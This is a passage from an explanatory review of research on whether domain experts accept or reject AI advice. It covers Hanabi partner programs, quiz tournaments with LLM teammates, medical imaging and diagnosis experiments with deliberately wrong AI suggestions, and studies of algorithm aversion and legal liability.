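Siu and colleagues suggest that experts play by recognising familiar situations, and that an unpredictable partner makes this knowledge useless. As support, they point out that more experienced players scored higher with SmartBot, while the same relationship with Other-Play was not statistically significant. The explanation is plausible, but the scores don't support it, because the two correlations (0.25 and 0.19) are too close to distinguish with 29 people.

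*The Role of Domain Expertise in Trusting and Following Explainable AI* (Bayer, Gimpel and Markgraf, 2022) reports an online experiment in which people with more expertise in the task also had less trust in an AI system that advised them on decisions. But people can distrust a system and still follow its advice. The Hanabi players couldn't replace their partner, and nobody counted how often they ignored a useful hint.

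### Why a champion can be a bad partner

The experts may have had good reasons to dislike Other-Play. Programs like it learn by *self-play*, which in Hanabi means playing millions of games with copies of themselves, and the copies can develop a private code. In some versions of Other-Play, for example, a hint about colour is a signal to discard the fifth card. A human partner who doesn't know the code learns only the colour of some cards.

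A private code raises a program's score with its copies and can ruin it with anyone else. In *The Hanabi Challenge* (2019), learning programs that had trained separately scored only slightly more than zero when they played together. Siu and colleagues collected published scores for many programs, and a few of them show how little a self-play score reveals about a program's value to a human partner:

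| Program | How it was made | Score with a copy of itself | Score with other programs | Score with people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAD | Learned | 24.0 | 3.0 | Not tested |
| SAD+AUX | Learned | 24.0 | 21.1 | 9.2 |
| Other-Play | Learned | 24.1 | 22.5 | 15.8 |
| Intentional AI | Written rules | 12.6 | 13.8 | 15.0 |

When each plays with a copy of itself, Intentional AI scores about half as much as Other-Play, but with people it scores almost as much. Its rules treat hints as purposeful, as human players do. The scores come from different experiments with different players, so small differences mean little. Other-Play's score with people comes from a small test in *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2020).

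Pairs of people average 17 on one Hanabi website, according to *Reinforcement Learning on Human Decision Models for Uniquely Collaborative AI Teammates* (2021). That is higher than any of the table's scores for AIs playing with people. An experienced player who would rather have a human partner than Other-Play may therefore be right, even though Other-Play scores close to perfect with copies of itself.

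Other-Play's competence as a partner should be judged by its score with these experts, which was only as good as SmartBot's. A developer who called it superhuman because of its self-play score, and concluded that experts who dislike it are biased, would be using the wrong measure. The experts weren't wrong to find it a frustrating partner, though they were wrong if they thought it lowered their scores.

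A self-play score predicts little about how people will get on with a program, so researchers have looked for better predictors. Siu, Peña and colleagues (2025), in *In Pursuit of Predictive Models of Human Preferences Toward AI Teammates*, first measured properties of Hanabi programs that they could test without human players, including how well the programs played. They then had 241 people team up with AI partners and checked how the measurements related to the players' preferences.

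Researchers have also started to include human partners for comparison. In *Measuring Successful Cooperation in Human-AI Teamwork* (2026), 94 people played two rounds of Hanabi with another person, two with a rule-based program derived from human play, and two with a program that had learned by playing with the rule-based one. A program that practises with a human-like partner has less opportunity to develop conventions that people don't understand. Including human partners also lets researchers check whether players judge machines more harshly than they judge people who play equally well. Siu and colleagues couldn't check this in 2021 because both partners in their study were programs.

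### Quiz players who could overrule two AIs

*AI, Take the Wheel* (Gor, Sung and colleagues, 2026) reports how often experts turned down correct suggestions in two quiz tournaments, a count missing from the chess and Hanabi evidence. The 23 human players averaged three years of experience in competitive quizzes, and some had appeared on national game shows. They formed nine teams, and each team picked two AI partners per game from a pool of 16 that ran on models such as GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

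In the most relevant part of the game, a team first agreed on its own answer to a question. It then saw both AIs' answers, each with an explanation and a confidence score, and gave a final answer. Across 1,440 of these decisions, the players' first answers were right 43% of the time, a randomly chosen AI partner was right 59% of the time, and the final answers were right 82% of the time. Unlike the radiologists, these experts did much better with AI than they or the AI did alone.

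One reason is that the question writers deliberately included some topics that were hard for AI and others that were hard for people. Another is that the players often knew enough to choose between two answers they hadn't thought of themselves. When the AIs disagreed, players were right 91% of the time when they used their own knowledge of the subject to pick an answer, but only 55% of the time when they went by the AIs' confidence scores.

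Gor and colleagues report that players kept a wrong answer in 3.9% of the cases where an AI had offered the right one (under-reliance), and gave up a right answer for an AI's wrong one in 1.7% of cases (over-reliance). Both figures are low compared with those from medicine. But the players were usually unsure of their first answer or had none, and then they had little to defend. The detailed results look different:

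| Players' first answer was wrong and an AI had the right one | Cases | Kept their wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| All cases | 998 | 3.9% |
| Players were unsure | 820 | 1.1% |
| Players were confident | 178 | 16.9% |
| Neither AI agreed with the players | 967 | 2.0% |
| One AI agreed with the players | 31 | 64.5% |

Confident players turned down the right answer about 15 times as often as unsure ones. Their rate of 17% is close to that of the ear doctors, who always had a diagnosis of their own. So when experts rarely reject correct advice, it may just be because the task was so hard that they rarely had an opinion. The case counts are approximate at best, because adding the cases in which players started out right gives 1,664, more than the 1,440 decisions in the study.

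### Was it a mistake to trust the AI that agreed?

In 31 cases, one AI gave the same wrong answer as the players and the other gave the right answer. The players kept their wrong answer in 20 of these cases (64.5%), which account for about half of all the correct answers they turned down. Gor and colleagues blame confirmation bias, the tendency to give too much weight to evidence for what one already believes.

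However, the players couldn't know that they were in one of these 31 cases. They could see only that one AI agreed with them and the other did not. To judge whether keeping their choice was a mistake, we also need to know how often players in this situation were right.

In the published breakdown, players started with a right answer in 666 cases, and the two AIs disagreed in 245 of these. Neither AI agreed with the players in at most 62 of the 245. That leaves at least 183 cases in which the players and one AI were right and the other AI was wrong, compared with 31 in which only the other AI was right. When exactly one side was right, it was the players' side at least 86% of the time.

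Keeping an answer that one AI had confirmed was therefore a good policy. Players who always did so would have got 31 questions wrong and at least 183 right. The actual players did better, because they changed their minds in 11 of the 31 cases and gave up a confirmed right answer only about three times. The rate of under-reliance is high because it covers only the cases in which this policy failed. Under-reliance would become a real problem if the AIs often shared the players' mistakes, since agreement would then be weaker evidence.

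### Did the best teams reject more?

Gor and colleagues describe skilled players in three different ways. In their introduction, they say that high-skill teams were especially likely to keep a wrong answer that an AI had confirmed, because expertise makes people overconfident. In their comparison of the nine teams, they found that skill at answering questions didn't predict skill at using AI. In an appendix, they report that high-skill players were better calibrated than low-skill ones, with a gap of 8% compared with 22%.

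The last two claims can both be true, because a player may have a good sense of how often they are right and still not know when an AI is right. The first claim is the weakest, because 31 cases among nine teams is only three or four per team, too few to compare strong teams with weak ones.

The team comparison shows a hint of the pattern that Allen and Choudhury found among IT workers. Teams of middling skill had the best balance between the two kinds of error. Some strong teams, such as Team 8, rejected too much good advice, while weak ones such as Team 4 accepted too much bad advice. That would fit stronger players having a stricter threshold for accepting advice, as the trained tutors did. But the comparison includes only a handful of teams, and even the weakest were experienced quiz players, so the tournament can't show how novices would have behaved.

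A strong team also relied on AI too little in another part of the game. In some rounds, any player or AI could interrupt a question to answer it, and the team lost points for a wrong answer. Teams could "mute" an AI to stop it from interrupting. After the beginning of a question about a large-headed man in a multi-coloured top hat, one AI answered "Willy Wonka" with 90% confidence. The right answer was Christ, and its team immediately asked to mute it.

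Muting was usually a good decision. Eight of the nine teams scored more points by muting than they would have by letting their AIs answer throughout. The exception was a strong team that muted too readily and missed points its AIs would have won. Muting too late was the more common mistake, made in 73% of muting decisions. When teams muted an AI too early, they were early by about ten questions in a round of 20. Muting early also kept teams from seeing the AI get later questions right, which might have changed their minds.

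## Are experts better at catching wrong AI advice?

Experts who reject some correct advice can still be useful overseers if they also reject much more wrong advice. Testing this requires giving people of differing expertise both correct and wrong advice, then counting how often they reject the correct advice and accept the wrong advice. The trained tutors rejected more of both, which suggests that they were stricter about accepting advice, not better at telling whether it was correct.

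### Chest X-rays with two wrong suggestions

In an early experiment of this sort, Gaube, Suresh and colleagues (*Do as AI say*, 2021) compared 138 radiologists with 127 physicians trained in internal or emergency medicine, who often look at chest X-rays but have less training in reading them. Each participant diagnosed eight cases from an X-ray, a short patient history and a suggested diagnosis. Six of the suggestions were right and two were wrong. Human experts had prepared all of them, but some participants read that they came from an AI and others that they came from an experienced radiologist.

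The radiologists rated the advice lower when it was labelled as coming from AI, while the other physicians' ratings did not differ significantly. The label made no significant difference to either group's diagnoses, so a survey of the radiologists' opinions would have been a poor guide to how often they rejected AI advice.

Both groups rated wrong advice lower than right advice, but the gap was 1.00 points among radiologists and 0.40 among the other physicians. The radiologists also diagnosed more accurately when the advice was wrong. In those cases, 28% of them got both diagnoses right and 28% got both wrong, compared with 17% and 42% of the other physicians.

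These shares imply that the radiologists gave the right diagnosis in about 50% of the cases with wrong advice, and the other physicians in about 38%. Gaube and colleagues also report how much better each group did with right advice, which puts accuracy in those cases at about 90% for the radiologists and 75% for the others. The radiologists rejected right advice less often (10% against 25%) and caught wrong advice more often. A stricter threshold for accepting advice can't produce that combination, so the radiologists must have been better at telling right advice from wrong.

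Jackson and colleagues count this experiment as one of two in their review that found experts less likely to follow wrong advice. They link this to experts' lower trust, which makes experts less likely to accept any recommendation, good or bad. Their explanation fits the tutors but not these radiologists, who accepted more of the good advice than the other physicians did.

The radiologists still missed half of the errors. Wrong advice lowered accuracy a lot on two X-rays with abnormalities behind the heart and at the tops of the lungs, where they are often overlooked. Some participants would probably have missed these abnormalities anyway, but they saw the advice before making any diagnosis of their own, so we can't tell which ones.

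### Mammograms

In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023), 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale for how suspicious a mammogram looks. A supposed AI suggested a category for each one. The first ten suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system, but 12 of the other 40 were wrong.

| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
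|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The very experienced radiologists, who averaged more than 15 years of experience according to Inside Precision Medicine, caught more than twice as many errors as the inexperienced group. They didn't reject more correct suggestions, which again suggests that they were better at telling right advice from wrong. AuntMinnie's *Breast radiologists impacted by automation bias when using AI* reports that the inexperienced radiologists were also the least confident in their own ratings.

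Even so, the very experienced radiologists gained almost nothing by checking the suggestions. At these rates, they would get about 71% of the last 40 mammograms right, compared with 70% for someone who accepted every suggestion. The inexperienced radiologists would get about 62% right.

*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, warns against applying these figures directly to practice because the AI was simulated. The test was also unusually hard, because the AI made no mistakes at first and was then wrong 30% of the time. Radiologists who had seen an early mistake might have been more careful.

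### Doctors and students looking at eardrums

Experts can catch an error because they already know the right answer, or because they hold on to that answer when the AI contradicts it. To separate the two, researchers need to know what people thought before they saw the advice. In *Diagnostic accuracy of otitis media with and without a fictitious AI support*, Hedman, Kosuta and colleagues (2025) asked 259 Swedish medical students and primary care physicians to diagnose 21 pictures of eardrums. They then immediately had the participants diagnose the same pictures again with suggestions from a made-up AI, which was wrong about three of them.

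In Hedman and colleagues' study, wrong AI suggestions lowered the most experienced physicians' accuracy on the three pictures from 56% to 36%. The researchers nevertheless write that these physicians, who had at least 11 years in practice, were not misled. The students' accuracy fell from 35% to 17%. The experienced physicians were 21 points ahead of the students before the wrong suggestions and 19 points ahead afterwards, so nearly all of their advantage came from what they already knew.

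The claim that the most experienced physicians were not misled seems to rest on the ratio of right answers people gave up after a wrong suggestion to right answers they kept. Hedman and colleagues take a ratio above 1 to mean that the AI misled people, and these physicians scored 0.9. But at 0.9, they still gave up about 47% of their right answers, compared with about 58% for the students, who scored 1.4.

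The experienced physicians also made better use of correct suggestions. When their first answer was wrong and the AI was right, they failed to correct it about 40% of the time, compared with about 52% for students. Being somewhat better at both rejecting wrong suggestions and using correct ones suggests that they were better at telling the two apart. But the study included only 34 experienced physicians, and with three wrong suggestions, one unusual picture could change the result considerably.

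### Professors and the AI's five mistakes

The Seoul study of ear doctors, in which professors and residents saw an AI's diagnosis three months after giving their own, suggests that experts can be both more discerning and stricter. When the AI's advice was wrong and conflicted with their first diagnosis, the professors caught 11 of 13 errors (85%), the senior residents 14 of 19 (74%) and the junior residents 8 of 17 (47%). These counts, calculated from Yi and colleagues' figures, exclude cases in which a doctor rejected the AI's diagnosis but was still wrong.

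These numbers are very small, and all 49 decisions concern the same five pictures, the only ones the AI got wrong. If the professors had missed the AI's mistake two more times, they would have caught 9 of 13 (69%), a smaller share than the senior residents. Even the gap between professors and junior residents could be due to chance (p = 0.06 on an exact test, which overstates the evidence by treating every decision as independent).

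If the pattern is real, the professors were better than the junior residents at telling correct advice from wrong advice, but they were mainly stricter than the senior residents, catching slightly more errors while rejecting far more correct advice.

### Chatbot advice with planted errors

In the trial *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Qazi and colleagues had 44 physicians in Pakistan work through six written cases in 75 minutes. All of the physicians had taken a 20-hour course on AI that included how to evaluate its output, and they could consult recommendations from GPT-4o. For half of them, the researchers planted errors in three of the six recommendations.

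In one case, a woman had drooping eyelids, weakness that worsened through the day, and antibodies associated with myasthenia gravis, a disease in which nerves fail to signal properly to muscles. According to Bihorac, the altered advice suggested ALS, a fatal disease of the nerve cells that control movement, and cited electrical muscle test results that the physicians had never received. A careful reader could have caught the error from either the antibodies or the missing test.

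The physicians who had flawed advice available scored lower for diagnostic reasoning than the others (73.3% against 84.9%) and put the right diagnosis first less often (76.1% of cases against 90.5%). These averages understate the harm from flawed advice because half of the first group's recommendations were sound. If that group did as well as the others on the cases with sound recommendations, it put the right diagnosis first in only about 62% of the cases with flawed ones.

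Participants often avoided the planted errors, but not always by catching them. NEJM Clinician reports that about 70% of participants consulted the chatbot, so the rest never saw its advice. The trial shows that medical training and a course on AI don't reliably protect people from wrong advice. It can't show whether senior physicians resist wrong advice better than junior ones, because it compared good advice with flawed advice, not experts with novices.

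Novices may be misled by wrong AI advice and still gain little from correct advice. In an experiment with 111 novice medical students, misleading AI explanations made the students less accurate, while correct ones produced no significant improvement (Teng, Tan and colleagues, 2026, *Impact of AI misinformation on diagnostic accuracy and confidence calibration*).

For *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025) gave 623 lay people and 153 primary care physicians right and wrong AI diagnoses of skin conditions. The lay people tended to defer to the AI whether it was right or wrong, but wrong advice did not mislead the physicians, according to MIT IMES's *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* says more cautiously that the effect fades sharply with clinical training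 but doesn't disappear. The physicians were not skin specialists, so general medical knowledge seems to have been enough to give them an advantage.

### Labels that the patients' recoveries contradicted

Physicians did much worse when their medical knowledge couldn't help them. *Doctors vs. Algorithms* (Vinas, Blanco and Matute, 2026) reports two experiments in which 223 physicians were asked to imagine treating a rare disease with a drug still in development. An AI had supposedly sorted 60 patients into 30 who were highly sensitive to the drug and 30 who were less sensitive. For each patient, the physician decided whether to give the drug and immediately learned whether the patient had recovered. The labels were meaningless, because both groups responded identically.

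| | Experiment 1 (105 physicians) | Experiment 2 (118 physicians) |
|---|---|---|
| Patients who recovered with the drug / without it | 70% / 20% | 70% / 70% |
| "Highly sensitive" patients who got the drug | 89% | 78% |
| "Less sensitive" patients who got the drug | 56% | 37% |
| Physicians' rating of the drug for "highly sensitive" patients (0–100) | 69.5 | 67.6 |
| The same for "less sensitive" patients | 51.0 | 47.2 |
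| Correct rating for both groups | 50 | 0 |

In the first experiment, the average physician withheld an effective drug from 13 of the 30 patients with the "less sensitive" label. Treating them would have produced about seven more recoveries. In the second experiment, the drug did nothing, but physicians rated it at least moderately effective.

The physicians also made the mistake harder to discover by following the labels. In the first experiment, they left only about three "highly sensitive" patients untreated, too few to judge what the drug did for that group. But they could have checked the labels by comparing treated patients across the two groups, since about 70% recovered in each. In the second experiment, a typical physician saw about 13 of 19 untreated "less sensitive" patients recover, compared with 8 of 11 treated ones, which was good evidence that the drug made little or no difference.

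Vinas and colleagues had earlier found the same pattern among anonymous internet users. The comparison is informal, because they hadn't described the labels in that study as coming from an AI. Still, the physicians averaged more than ten years in practice and showed no sign of being generally sceptical of AI. Having a better opinion of AI also didn't make them follow the labels more.

Trusting the labels may have been reasonable at first. Vinas and colleagues point out that most doctors learn to follow tested classification systems unless they have a strong reason not to, and these physicians probably assumed that someone had tested this one. The researchers suggest that doctors with research training might be quicker to question such labels, but nobody has tested this. Because the disease and the drug were invented, the experiments measured how well physicians learn from results, not whether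 specialists can recognise errors in their own field.

### More discerning, more sceptical or both?

The table compares the studies that counted errors both when the advice was correct and when it was wrong. It includes the tutoring study and the endoscopy study of Barrett's oesophagus. The endoscopy study's counts imply that the experts were right in 14 of the 42 decisions in which the AI was wrong, and the non-experts in 41 of 112. Discrimination is the distance between correct and wrong advice in the bell-curve model, measured in standard deviations. A value of 0 means that people couldn't tell them apart.

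| Task and group | Wrong despite correct advice | Right despite wrong advice | Discrimination | Accepting everything is better if the AI's accuracy is above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays (Gaube and colleagues): other physicians | 25% | 38% | 0.4 | 60% |
| Chest X-rays: radiologists | 10% | 50% | 1.3 | 84% |
| Mammograms (Dratsch and colleagues): inexperienced | 20% | 20% | 0.0 | 49% |
| Mammograms: very experienced | 18% | 46% | 0.8 | 72% |
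| Eardrums (Hedman and colleagues): students | 17% | 17% | 0.0 | 50% |
| Eardrums: 11 or more years in practice | 13% | 36% | 0.8 | 73% |
| Barrett's oesophagus: non-experts | 19% | 37% | 0.6 | 66% |
| Barrett's oesophagus: experts | 19% | 33% | 0.4 | 63% |
| Praise for students: non-tutors | 11% | 20% | 0.4 | 65% |
| Praise for students: trained tutors | 18% | 30% | 0.4 | 63% |

Experts were more discerning than non-experts with chest X-rays, mammograms and eardrums. They were no more discerning with Barrett's oesophagus or with praise, where the tutors were only stricter. This is probably because the experts in the Barrett's and praise studies were little or no better than the non-experts when working without AI. People seem to catch an AI's errors when they know more about the particular case, which a senior title or long service doesn't guarantee.

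Part of the difference between tasks could come from how the studies scored answers. With chest X-rays, mammograms and eardrums, people had more than two possible answers, so they could reject a wrong suggestion and still give another wrong answer. In the table, such answers count as failures to catch the error, which makes less skilled people look more gullible than they were. The praise task, and in effect the Barrett's task, had only two possible answers, and experts showed no advantage in either.

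But this can't explain everything. When the AI suggested too high a category for a mammogram, inexperienced radiologists followed it significantly more than very experienced ones (an average bias score of 4.0 against 1.2). The experienced physicians in the eardrum study also gave up fewer of their right answers than the students did.

Human reviewers may also add the most when a picture contains unusual features or irrelevant objects. In the skin study, people did better than the AI on such pictures, while the AI did better when signs of disease were subtle, according to HospiMedica's *New Study Highlights Benefits and Risks of AI Explanations in Clinical Diagnosis*. An expert who overrides the AI is therefore more likely to be right when the picture has unusual features or irrelevant objects than when the signs of disease are subtle.

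Even good reviewers do better than accepting all of an AI's advice only if the AI's accuracy is below a limit, shown in the last column of the table. If reviewers catch a share c of wrong advice and reject a share f of correct advice, the limit is c/(c + f). For the radiologists it was about 84%, assuming their error rates would stay the same with a better AI. The ear doctors' AI was already right 95% of the time.

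The limit is higher when accepting wrong advice does more harm than rejecting correct advice. If it did four times as much harm, the radiologists' review would be worthwhile up to an AI accuracy of about 95%, and the other physicians' up to about 86%.

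## Why would knowing more make people accept less?

People resisted accurate advice from formulas long before modern AI. In 1954 the psychologist Paul Meehl reviewed 20 studies that compared human and statistical forecasts of outcomes such as academic performance and parole violations, and found that the statistical forecasts were better. Grove and colleagues later pooled 136 studies and found that formulas were about 10% more accurate on average.

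*Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) lists objections that critics have raised to formulas over the years. They thought formulas were dehumanising, could not learn, and could not treat people as individuals or use qualitative information. The paper also cites a 1986 experiment by Arkes, Dawes and Christensen in which people who knew the subject better relied less on a formula's forecasts and did worse as a result.

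Many of those early formulas just added up a few weighted numbers, so experts can't be resisting machines mainly because modern neural networks are hard to understand. *An Anatomy of Algorithm Aversion* (2024) lists other possible reasons, including a wish for control and a belief that people have unique skills. Seven explanations apply most directly to experts. Some concern only machines, while others would make experts resist advice from anyone.

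### Experts have more reasons of their own

Yaniv and Kleinberger suggested that people favour their own estimates because they know the reasons behind them and can't see the adviser's reasons. Experts usually have more reasons, so they would discount advice more. If this is right, they would discount a colleague's advice about as much as a machine's, and would be more open to advice when they aren't weighing it against their own answer.

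The national security professionals fit the first prediction, since they took little advice from either source. Dietvorst and colleagues found some support for the second. Their participants were more willing to bet on a statistical model over a stranger's forecasts than over their own. However, this compares two separate experiments with mostly student-age participants.

Nobody has shown that experts discount advice more because they have more reasons for their own answers. An experimenter could ask experts and novices to list their reasons before seeing the advice, then check whether those with longer lists change their answers less. More reasons should also make an estimate more accurate, which justifies some of the extra discounting. Experts lose accuracy by discounting advice only if their attachment to their answers grows faster than their skill.

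### Experts are too sure of their first answer

Overconfidence could lead even someone who combines estimates perfectly to give advice very little weight. In the earlier example, the expert has an error spread of 10, the adviser has a spread of 8, and their errors are unrelated, so the best weight on the advice is 0.61. If the expert believes their own spread is 5, they will calculate a weight of 5²/(5² + 8²), or 0.28, which is close to the usual shift of about a third.

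This explanation predicts that people who become more confident in themselves will reject more advice, even if their opinion of the adviser stays the same. Dietvorst and colleagues tested this almost by accident. They asked 206 people to forecast how well business students had done relative to their classmates, and paid some for getting within 5 percentiles of the truth and others for getting within 20. The easier target raised people's confidence in their own forecasts to 3.20 on a five-point scale, against 2.67 for everyone else, while their confidence in the statistical model hardly differed (2.84 against 2.73). People given the easier target chose the model less often, even though its forecasts were also more likely to meet that target. In a statistical analysis, their higher confidence in themselves accounted for the difference.

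*Knowing About Knowing* (2023) also finds that an illusion of competence can keep people from relying on AI appropriately. So overconfidence does lead people to turn down good advice, but it is much less clear that experts are more overconfident than novices. The expert endoscopists were more confident than their colleagues even when wrong, but the stronger quiz players judged their own accuracy better than the weaker ones.

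### Experience and trust among dermatologists

Küper, Lodde and colleagues (2025), in *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems*, tested several personal characteristics at once. They asked 223 dermatologists in Germany to rate 24 pictures of skin lesions on a scale from definitely benign to definitely malignant. The dermatologists then saw an AI's rating and could change their own. They knew the AI was right about 80% of the time.

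The dermatologists barely used the AI's answers. Their accuracy rose from about 64% to 65%, though copying the AI would have raised it to 79%. When a dermatologist's first answer was wrong and the AI's was right, the dermatologist corrected it in only 139 of 1,384 cases (10%).

More experienced dermatologists trusted the AI less and gave its advice less weight. Lower trust accounted for part of the drop in weight, about 0.001 per year of experience. Over 30 years that adds up to 0.03, or about 30% of the average weight of roughly 0.1. Liking technology, feeling in control of it and enjoying hard thinking made no detectable difference.

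Greater skill doesn't seem to justify the lower trust. Without help, dermatologists with more than five years' experience were right 64.1% of the time, and those with less were right 63.5%. Still, the more experienced group didn't lose out by trusting the AI less. They gained 1.1 points from it and the others gained 0.7, a difference well within chance.

Küper and colleagues also found that trust had the same effect on reliance whether or not the dermatologists were confident in their first answers. This isn't strong evidence against the overconfidence explanation, because it concerns only how confidence changes the effect of trust, and the researchers inferred confidence from how close a rating was to either end of the scale.

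### Experts punish a machine's mistakes

If people forgive human errors more easily than a machine's, experts may reject more of the machine's advice because they notice more of its errors. The main evidence that people forgive machines less easily comes from five experiments by Dietvorst and colleagues.

In the first, 361 people played the part of admissions officers. They saw details of real business students, such as test scores and work experience, and forecast each student's later success as a percentile of the class. A statistical model made the same forecasts from the same information. The experiment had three steps:

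1. Participants went through 15 practice forecasts with feedback. One group saw how well the model did, another saw how well they did themselves, a third saw both, and a control group skipped this step.
2. Everyone chose whether their own forecasts or the model's would determine their pay for the next ten students.
3. They made the ten forecasts, at a dollar for each one within 5 percentiles of the truth.

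The second experiment used different payment rules. In two more, 410 and 1,036 online participants ranked US states by number of airline passengers. In the last experiment, 354 people chose between the model's forecasts and another participant's.

People's errors were always larger than the model's, by 15–29% in forecasts about the students and by 90–97% in forecasts about the airline passengers. Of the 741 participants who saw both sets of practice forecasts, 83% saw the model do better. Yet in all four experiments that varied what people saw, those who had seen the model's forecasts were less likely to choose it.

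Participants' confidence ratings show how differently they treated the two kinds of error. These are approximate changes on the five-point scale, averaged over the groups that did and didn't see each set of forecasts:

| Task and human alternative | Change in confidence in the model after seeing its results | Change in confidence in the human after seeing theirs |
|---|---|---|
| Business students, oneself | −0.54 | −0.09 |
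| Airline passengers, oneself (410 people) | −0.17 | 0.00 |
| Airline passengers, oneself (1,036 people) | −0.33 | −0.04 |
| Business students, another participant | −0.42 | −0.18 |

Confidence in the human fell significantly only when the human was someone else, so some of people's leniency towards human error is leniency towards their own errors. But people still lost more than twice as much confidence in the model as in the stranger.

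Losing some confidence in the model was reasonable. Before seeing any results, the control group in the first experiment expected the model to come within 5 percentiles of the truth 47% of the time, but it did so only about 18% of the time. Its average error was 22–23 percentiles, hardly better than the error of about 25 from guessing "50th percentile" for every student. The participants' mistake was to abandon the model for their own forecasts, which came within 5 percentiles only 14% of the time.

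The effect was also weaker where the model had its biggest advantage. The correlation between seeing both sets of results and rejecting the model was 0.38 in the first experiment, but 0.12 and 0.15 in the two airline experiments. Some people in the larger airline experiment thought the model was more likely than they were to make a perfect forecast. Of these, 63% chose the model if they hadn't seen its results, and 55% chose it if they had.

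A later experiment didn't find the unequal punishment. Leffrang, Bösch and Müller (2023), in *Do People Recover from Algorithm Aversion?*, had 87 people in the UK forecast river levels over ten rounds to decide how high to stack sandbags. Half received advice from an "algorithm", and half received the same numbers from an "expert". The first piece of advice was very bad, and following it cost participants 30% of their starting money. The later advice was good.

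After the bad advice, the weight people gave the algorithm changed about as much as the weight they gave the expert. By the tenth round, the weight on the algorithm had risen by about 0.3 more. The sample was so small that the study could have missed a difference of 0.25 in either direction after the first round. Participants saw the adviser's average past error in every round and could take part of the advice, whereas Dietvorst and colleagues' participants had to choose one forecaster outright. People may forgive a machine's mistake more readily when they can see its overall record.

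People also differ widely in how they respond to algorithms. In an experiment on choosing between investment funds run by humans and by algorithms, *Two distinct and separable processes underlie individual differences in algorithm adherence* found about as many people who were averse to algorithms as people who preferred them. Those who expected less of the algorithms gave more weight to the algorithms' errors. A study could therefore find aversion or preference depending on who took part.

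None of these experiments tests whether experts react more strongly to a machine's errors than novices do. The participants were mostly students and online workers, and the experimenters showed them the errors. At work, experts have to notice the errors themselves, and novices may never find out about them.

### Experts think machines lack tacit knowledge

*Tacit knowledge* is knowledge that people use but can't fully put into words, such as a sense that a company's founders will cope when things go wrong. Experts who think a machine lacks it should reject advice that seems to require it but still accept advice that doesn't.

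*Asymmetric Algorithm Aversion* reports this pattern among experts who assess investments, in two randomized experiments, a field study and interviews. AI advice against investing had a significant influence on the experts, but advice to invest did not. They believed that explicit criteria alone could rule a project out, but that recognising a good one also took tacit knowledge. When the AI recommended investing, they looked more closely at the tacit considerations and often disagreed with it.

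*Asymmetric Influence in AI-Augmented Systems* (Basu, Garimella and colleagues, 2021) uses field data from a website where a bot and then human experts rated *initial coin offerings*, in which a new project raises money by selling digital tokens. Experts followed the bot's low ratings but departed from its high ones. The same experts weren't influenced by other human experts, so "aversion" to AI describes only part of their behavior.

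*Asymmetric Algorithm Aversion* did not find that experts followed human advisers' warnings more readily than their encouragement. This counts against the idea that experts followed the bot's warnings more readily because they hate losing money or because most new ventures fail. The experts could still have been right that the bot's low ratings were more reliable than its high ones.

Their approach had a drawback. The researchers told Gies Business (2020) that the experts were good at identifying overrated projects but struggled to champion good ones that were underrated. Yet people tend to think humans excel at this. Participants in the student-forecasting experiments of Dietvorst and colleagues rated humans well above the model at finding underappreciated candidates.

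Those participants weren't experts, so non-experts hold the belief too. It also depends on the task. People thought humans were better than the model at spotting exceptions among business students, but not among US states. Experts may hold the belief more strongly because they use more tacit knowledge. For example, venture capital practitioners interviewed for *The impact of artificial intelligence on venture capital* said AI struggles to replicate conviction and gut feeling. But nobody has compared how experts and novices respond to the same positive and negative advice.

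### Experts have to answer for the decision

Professionals may reject advice to protect their standing. *Reputational Algorithm Aversion* (2024) gives a mathematical model of how this could happen. A worker sees an algorithm's forecast, forms an opinion and makes a final forecast, while others try to judge the worker's skill. Skilled workers more often have good reason to disagree with the algorithm, so disagreeing looks like a sign of skill. Workers then override the algorithm even when their own information is worse.

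The model predicts more overriding when the algorithm is less certain, because a wrong override then reduces accuracy less. It also implies that overriding should fall when nobody is watching. But the dermatologists answered anonymously and without pay, and they still rejected nine out of ten useful corrections. Reputation can't have been the immediate reason, though it may have shaped their habits. The model also doesn't clearly predict that established experts will override most, since they may have less to prove than junior colleagues.

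Legal liability now seems to push American doctors the other way. The mock-jury research by Bernstein and colleagues, which had more than 1,300 participants, also included a version of each case without any AI. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) gives these results for the brain bleed:

| What jurors learned about the AI | Share siding against the radiologist |
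|---|---|
| No AI mentioned | Just over 56% |
| The AI missed the bleed too | About 50% |
| The AI missed it too, and jurors learned how often its all-clears are wrong | About 33% |
| The AI found the bleed | Nearly 75% |

A radiologist who wrongly overrules an AI thus does worse in court than one whose mistake the AI shared. A follow-up with 282 mock jurors, described in Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* (2026), suggests that how the radiologist came to disagree also matters. When the radiologist had looked at the scan only once, after the AI flagged it, nearly 75% of jurors thought the radiologist had failed in their duty. When the radiologist had also read the scan before seeing the AI's result, 53% did. Grayson Baird, one of the researchers, says that radiologists now have an incentive to go along with AI, because wrongly disagreeing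 with it will count against them.

These were hypothetical cases, and Bettelheim reports that few legal precedents exist. Doctors may also not know how jurors would react, and they act on the risks they think they face. The senior IT workers worried about having to answer for a faulty repair, so responsibility can make people cautious about a machine's suggestion. But the general claim that liability makes experts reject AI is wrong for a radiologist deciding whether to dismiss an AI's flag.

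A doctor could lose respect both for using an AI and for contradicting it. Dietvorst and colleagues cite research by Shaffer and colleagues in which people judged professionals more harshly for consulting an algorithm than for consulting a person, which gives doctors a reason to avoid AI. But Shannon (2026), in *In online experiment, AI disagreement increased perceived laziness and uncertainty*, describes an experiment in which people thought a simulated doctor was lazier when an AI disagreed with the doctor.

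### A correct answer looks wrong when it comes by a strange route

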